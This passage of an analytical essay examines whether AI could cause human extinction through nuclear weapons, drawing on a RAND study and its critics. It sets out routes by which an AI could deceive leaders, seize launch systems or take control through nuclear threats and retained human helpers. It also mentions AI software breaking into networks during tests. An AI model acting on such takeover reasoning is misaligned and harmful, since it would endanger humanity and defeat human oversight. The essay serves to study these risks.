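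Anderson writes that the commission based the label on expert opinion and a 2022 forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 80 subject experts. The label does not come from a new model of nuclear winter in which everybody dies. The organizers' post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, as 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts. For nuclear weapons alone, the superforecasters' figure was 0.074 percent, or about 1 in 1,350.

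In that tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000. If only a few thousand people survived in New Zealand, the tournament would have counted that as extinction, whereas RAND would count them as survivors who might revive the species. If the commission adopted the tournament's definition as well as its odds, its definition of extinction is slightly easier to meet than RAND's. The difference is small, and a chance of 1 in 1,350 is compatible with Vermeer's view that a nuclear war would "probably" leave survivors.

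The commission's estimate of the harm is much lower than its label suggests. According to *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the commission put the toll of nuclear conflict at about 133 million deaths, less than 2 percent of humanity. That figure is too low to be the toll of a war that ends the species. It would fit a limited war, or a far larger toll that the commission had scaled down because such a war was so unlikely.

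### More than one winter

The RAND report is worded more narrowly than Vermeer's article. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* quotes the report's conclusion that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk" and calls it "hardly comforting". The word "single" leaves open what would happen if a pathogen, a natural disaster or more nuclear weapons struck afterward.

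An attacker could try to cause a second nuclear winter by holding back half of the stockpile until the survivors had run out of stored food. This would be difficult because cities that had already burned would have little left to burn. By the rough rate above, each half could produce around 200 Tg of soot if there were enough fuel to burn, more than in the case for which Xia's team estimated over five billion deaths. The total would stay under Vermeer's ceiling, but the cold and darkness would last longer than in any of the simulations described here.

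## How an AI could bring about nuclear use, and whether it could finish the task

The estimates of blast, fallout and soot all start with an AI that can already launch every warhead on Earth. The RAND study also considers how an AI might bring about nuclear use, and what it would still have to do after the war. Starting the war is probably easier, because a leader who believed a false report could do it. Hunting down the survivors would take years of deliberate effort by machines that could run without people.

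### Three routes to nuclear use

According to The Sociable's summary of the report, a government could deliberately give AI models a role in nuclear command and control (the people, rules and systems through which a state orders the use of its nuclear weapons). An AI could also deceive the people who make the decisions. The report distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages about an adversary that convince leaders they have to strike, from "hard" disinformation, or manipulated technical data or signals. Finally, an AI could take control of nuclear systems without authorization. The researchers expected it to act through computer systems rather than physically, at some future point when safeguards had become weak.

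These are alternatives, since an AI that had fooled a president would not need access to the launch systems. The Sociable, however, goes on to treat them as steps that an AI would have to complete together.

According to the Existential Risk Observatory, Vermeer and his coauthors considered deception and unauthorized control serious risks. They expected humanity to survive a single nuclear winter, so they did not call either one an extinction risk. The Observatory mentions no such judgment on deliberate integration, but that is little evidence that they thought it safe. They were therefore reassured by the physical limits of the arsenal, and were much less confident about the safeguards around it.

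### AI in the decision chain

The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear launch chain with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. In most published accounts, officers in a bunker still had to act. Plans for AI are more modest so far. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the Federation of American Scientists expects AI to play a larger role in US nuclear forces, starting with early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Better detection could strengthen deterrence, but the federation also lists hazards such as automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment), false outputs and software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

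Some governments might want less human control, because a threat to retaliate is more believable if nobody can call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective for similar reasons. But nobody could call off a response to a false alarm either.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers some evidence of how current AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear states. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale attacks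 on the other country were rare, but no model surrendered or gave way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

These results are a good reason to keep language models away from launch decisions, but they are weak evidence about how likely a war is. The states were fictional, no human could block a model's decision to use a weapon, and a model playing a leader in a crisis may reproduce the dramatic stories in its training data. Payne also had no human players to compare the models with. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that models agreed with national security experts on many points but could be more aggressive.

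AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more dismissive. It describes the King's College study as one of scores of similar projects, funded by millions of dollars in grants from RAND and others, and traces the underlying fear to a science fiction trope. Neither point bears on whether the models escalated.

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, calls this consensus encouraging but notes that it is nonbinding. He worries that it draws attention away from the more complicated question of how AI is entering the rest of the nuclear command and control system. Russia,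 which has the largest stockpile, made neither promise. A state could also keep both promises and still have its president act on a warning, analysis and list of options supplied by an AI.

### Misleading or hurrying the people in charge

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources. An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot to assess the ship's manifest. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), which relays CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals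 intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked into the report and found the error.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not learn what the cargo was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, and Geo News reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The claim that the report almost started a war is one anonymous person's judgment. Boarding a ship is many steps away from a nuclear exchange, and China might have responded with a protest. But the incident does show how a false claim can pass through a military organization once it looks like an ordinary intelligence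 report. Humans were in control throughout, and one of them introduced the error without any AI trying to deceive anyone.

The pressure to use these tools is growing. A Pentagon strategy released in January 2026 aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

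Psychologist Paul Slovic and security scholar Herbert Lin consider this kind of failure the main danger. In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026, they argue that AI could start a nuclear war by flooding leaders with warnings, images and interpretations faster than they can digest them. The AI need not launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm, and the information might even be correct. In one of their examples, an AI accurately detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

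The argument draws on a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a large city that would end the war sooner and spare American troops.

| What participants saw | Support for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Only a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
| Only a strike that would kill 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
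| Both strikes side by side | 40%, of which 5.1 points for the larger strike |

Support fell by only four percentage points when the number of deaths was twenty times higher. Slovic and Lin attribute this to psychic numbing, in which feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Seeing the larger strike also made the smaller one look better. So a system that gave a president accurate casualty figures for several options could still push the decision toward nuclear use.

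The experiment tested members of the public who had time to think and did not use AI. It is good evidence that people judge mass death badly, but the claim that AI will make this worse in a real crisis is a reasonable extrapolation rather than a finding. The concern is an old one at RAND. The World Economic Forum (2018) introduced a RAND paper on AI and nuclear war with the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, when a computer reported incoming missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided not to believe it. The paper's premise was that computers might lead humans into devastating decisions.

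Petrov's doubt helped prevent a disaster, but widespread doubt also has drawbacks. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that simple AI fakes were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). He expected this to make it harder for the country to act together to deter or defend against an attack. In a nuclear crisis, leaders who trusted nothing might ignore a false warning, but they might also dismiss a genuine message that the other side was standing down.

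### Taking control without permission

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry talks about rogue AI while paying little attention to an incident involving a Chinese ship, in which a language model nearly misled its human supervisors. His comparison is fair about how a war could start. But he also writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, which the physical evidence does little to support. Even if the US and China used every warhead they own, they would use less than half of the global stockpile.

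Biddle's article also contains some of the best recent evidence that an AI could seize a nuclear arsenal, a route he plays down. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests, though no one had told it to attack them. Nuclear command systems are much harder targets than corporate networks, and states deliberately keep people and physical barriers between a computer and a launch. The incidents are weak evidence that an AI could seize an arsenal, but they show that an AI can gain access its developers never meant it to have.

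### What the AI would still need after the war

Vermeer's team identified four capabilities that an AI would need to cause human extinction by any method: the objective of killing everyone, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer concluded in Scientific American that an attempt would fail if even one were missing. A nuclear war could begin without most of these capabilities, and the Chinese ship incident involved none of them.

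The objective matters most after a nuclear exchange, because only an AI that wanted everyone dead would go on to kill the survivors. A government that went to war over a false report would have no reason to pursue people in remote places such as Patagonia. Even a hostile AI might stop before killing everyone if it wanted only to prevent people from interfering with it, since the survivors would be unable to.

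Control over launch systems is of little use once the missiles are gone, so such an AI would then need another physical means of killing the survivors. Under the famine estimates for 150 Tg of soot, about a billion people would survive. Killing that many in countryside with 100 people per square kilometer would take roughly 300,000 warheads of 100 kilotons, about 25 times the global stockpile, and more as the population thinned out. The AI would probably need large numbers of robots or drones instead, and these would need fuel, spare parts and communications.

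After a nuclear war, an AI could persuade people to do some of the work that would otherwise need robots. Survivors might not know that an AI had caused the war, and it could recruit helpers by posing as a government and offering food. But it could talk only to people with a working radio or phone. Communities on remote islands or in mountain valleys would be the hardest to deceive as well as the hardest to reach physically. Before the war, an AI could use the whole internet to persuade people, and it would need to stay hidden only until the launch.

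The hardest requirement for an AI to meet after a nuclear war is surviving without people to maintain it. In their pathogen scenario, Vermeer and his coauthors wrote that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A pandemic would leave the buildings standing, but a nuclear attack would destroy power plants, data centers, ports and chip factories along with the people who run them. It could also damage electronics far away through an electromagnetic pulse, which Vermeer examined in a November 2025 paper as a possible weapon against a rogue AI. Backup generators at data centers usually have fuel for a few days, while the cold and darkness would last for years and the soot would reduce the output of solar panels.

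To produce as much soot as possible, the AI would have to burn the richest and most fuel-dense cities, which also contain much of its own infrastructure. If it spared that infrastructure, it would also spare many people nearby, who might work out what was happening and cut the power. It could avoid this problem by preparing hardened sites and a self-sufficient robotic industry in advance, but such an enormous project would be hard to hide, and an AI that had completed it might no longer need nuclear weapons.

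Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He points out that developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception. Those observations are relevant to persuasion and concealment, but there is no comparable evidence that an AI could mine fuel, repair power lines and manufacture its own chips with nobody left to help.

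### Combining nuclear war with other methods

The RAND study concedes that an attacker could pair a pandemic with nuclear strikes, which weakens any conclusion reached by considering one method at a time. But the combined effect would not simply be the sum of the separate effects.

If a disease killed 99 percent of people evenly across the world, about 82 million would survive. By the estimate for 100-kiloton warheads over dense cities, the explosions from the whole stockpile could reach at most about a quarter of humanity. If the survivors stayed where they were, the warheads would reach about the same share of them, leaving some 60 million. The strikes would be much deadlier if the survivors had gathered in a few places, as the report's phrase "surviving human population centers" implies. Famine would be less of a threat than in a nuclear war alone, because the world's grain stocks, which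 normally last three to four months, could in theory feed 1 percent of the population for at least 25 years, although most grain would not keep that long.

Other combinations have similar problems. A war would stop most of the travel that spreads a disease and destroy much of the industry that could make greenhouse gases. Adding nuclear weapons to another plan might therefore help an attacker less than expected. None of this rules out extinction, and hunger, radiation and illness could easily be worse together than these rough estimates imply.

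Time may be a bigger problem for the survivors. Vermeer and his coauthors accepted that survivors would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. If the AI had outlasted the war, it could attack again, perhaps decades later.

### If the AI took control first

Vermeer counted how many people a weapon could kill. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* rejects this method on two grounds. One is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could use methods other than the three RAND examined. The RAND authors were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. A chess beginner can't predict how a grandmaster will win, but would be foolish to conclude that the grandmaster won't win.

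The Observatory's other objection is more damaging because it doesn't depend on an unknown weapon. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million people. An AI might likewise need only to show enough force that people stopped resisting, and it could use propaganda and hired helpers to make this easier. Once in control, it could bring about extinction by any means and at any pace, since it might stay in control for billions of years. In the comments, the Observatory suggests that the AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext.

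On this view, an AI might benefit most from a nuclear arsenal by leaving most of it unused. An AI that had seized some nuclear weapons could destroy one city and threaten the rest. The threat would be credible for much the same reason that automated threats may be more credible than human ones. The AI could also keep its human maintainers, who would obey it and run the power plants until robots could replace them. With their help, it could slowly gain the ability to operate without people, which looked like the hardest capability to obtain after a nuclear war.

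When the Observatory shared the post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that it needed a concrete example. Another accepted that humans can't reason as a superhuman entity would, but argued that even that entity would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should start by naming a strategy that works. The commenter added that loss of control does not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone, and that raising it changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might cause extinction.

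The point about the study's scope is correct, but a narrow question can leave out the most likely way for something to happen. The demand for a concrete strategy is harder for the Observatory to meet. Its examples describe what an AI could do once everyone obeyed it, but give much less detail on how it would get and keep that obedience. Rotterdam is a weak precedent because Germany already had an army in the country, the Dutch government continued the war from London, and the occupation ended after five years. The Observatory's scenario requires control that nobody ever overturns, and the Observatory admits that the scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

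The objections don't affect RAND's physical claims. If the existing warheads can't kill everyone, a superintelligence couldn't kill everyone with them either, although it might build more. The objections weaken, but don't refute, the finding that an AI would need all four capabilities, because an AI already in control could acquire some of them later and might have little left to hide. Vermeer's broader statement that it would be "very hard" for AI to get rid of humanity is more vulnerable to the objections. It assumes that billions of people would be free to flee, hide and fight back, and killing them would be much easier if they had already surrendered.
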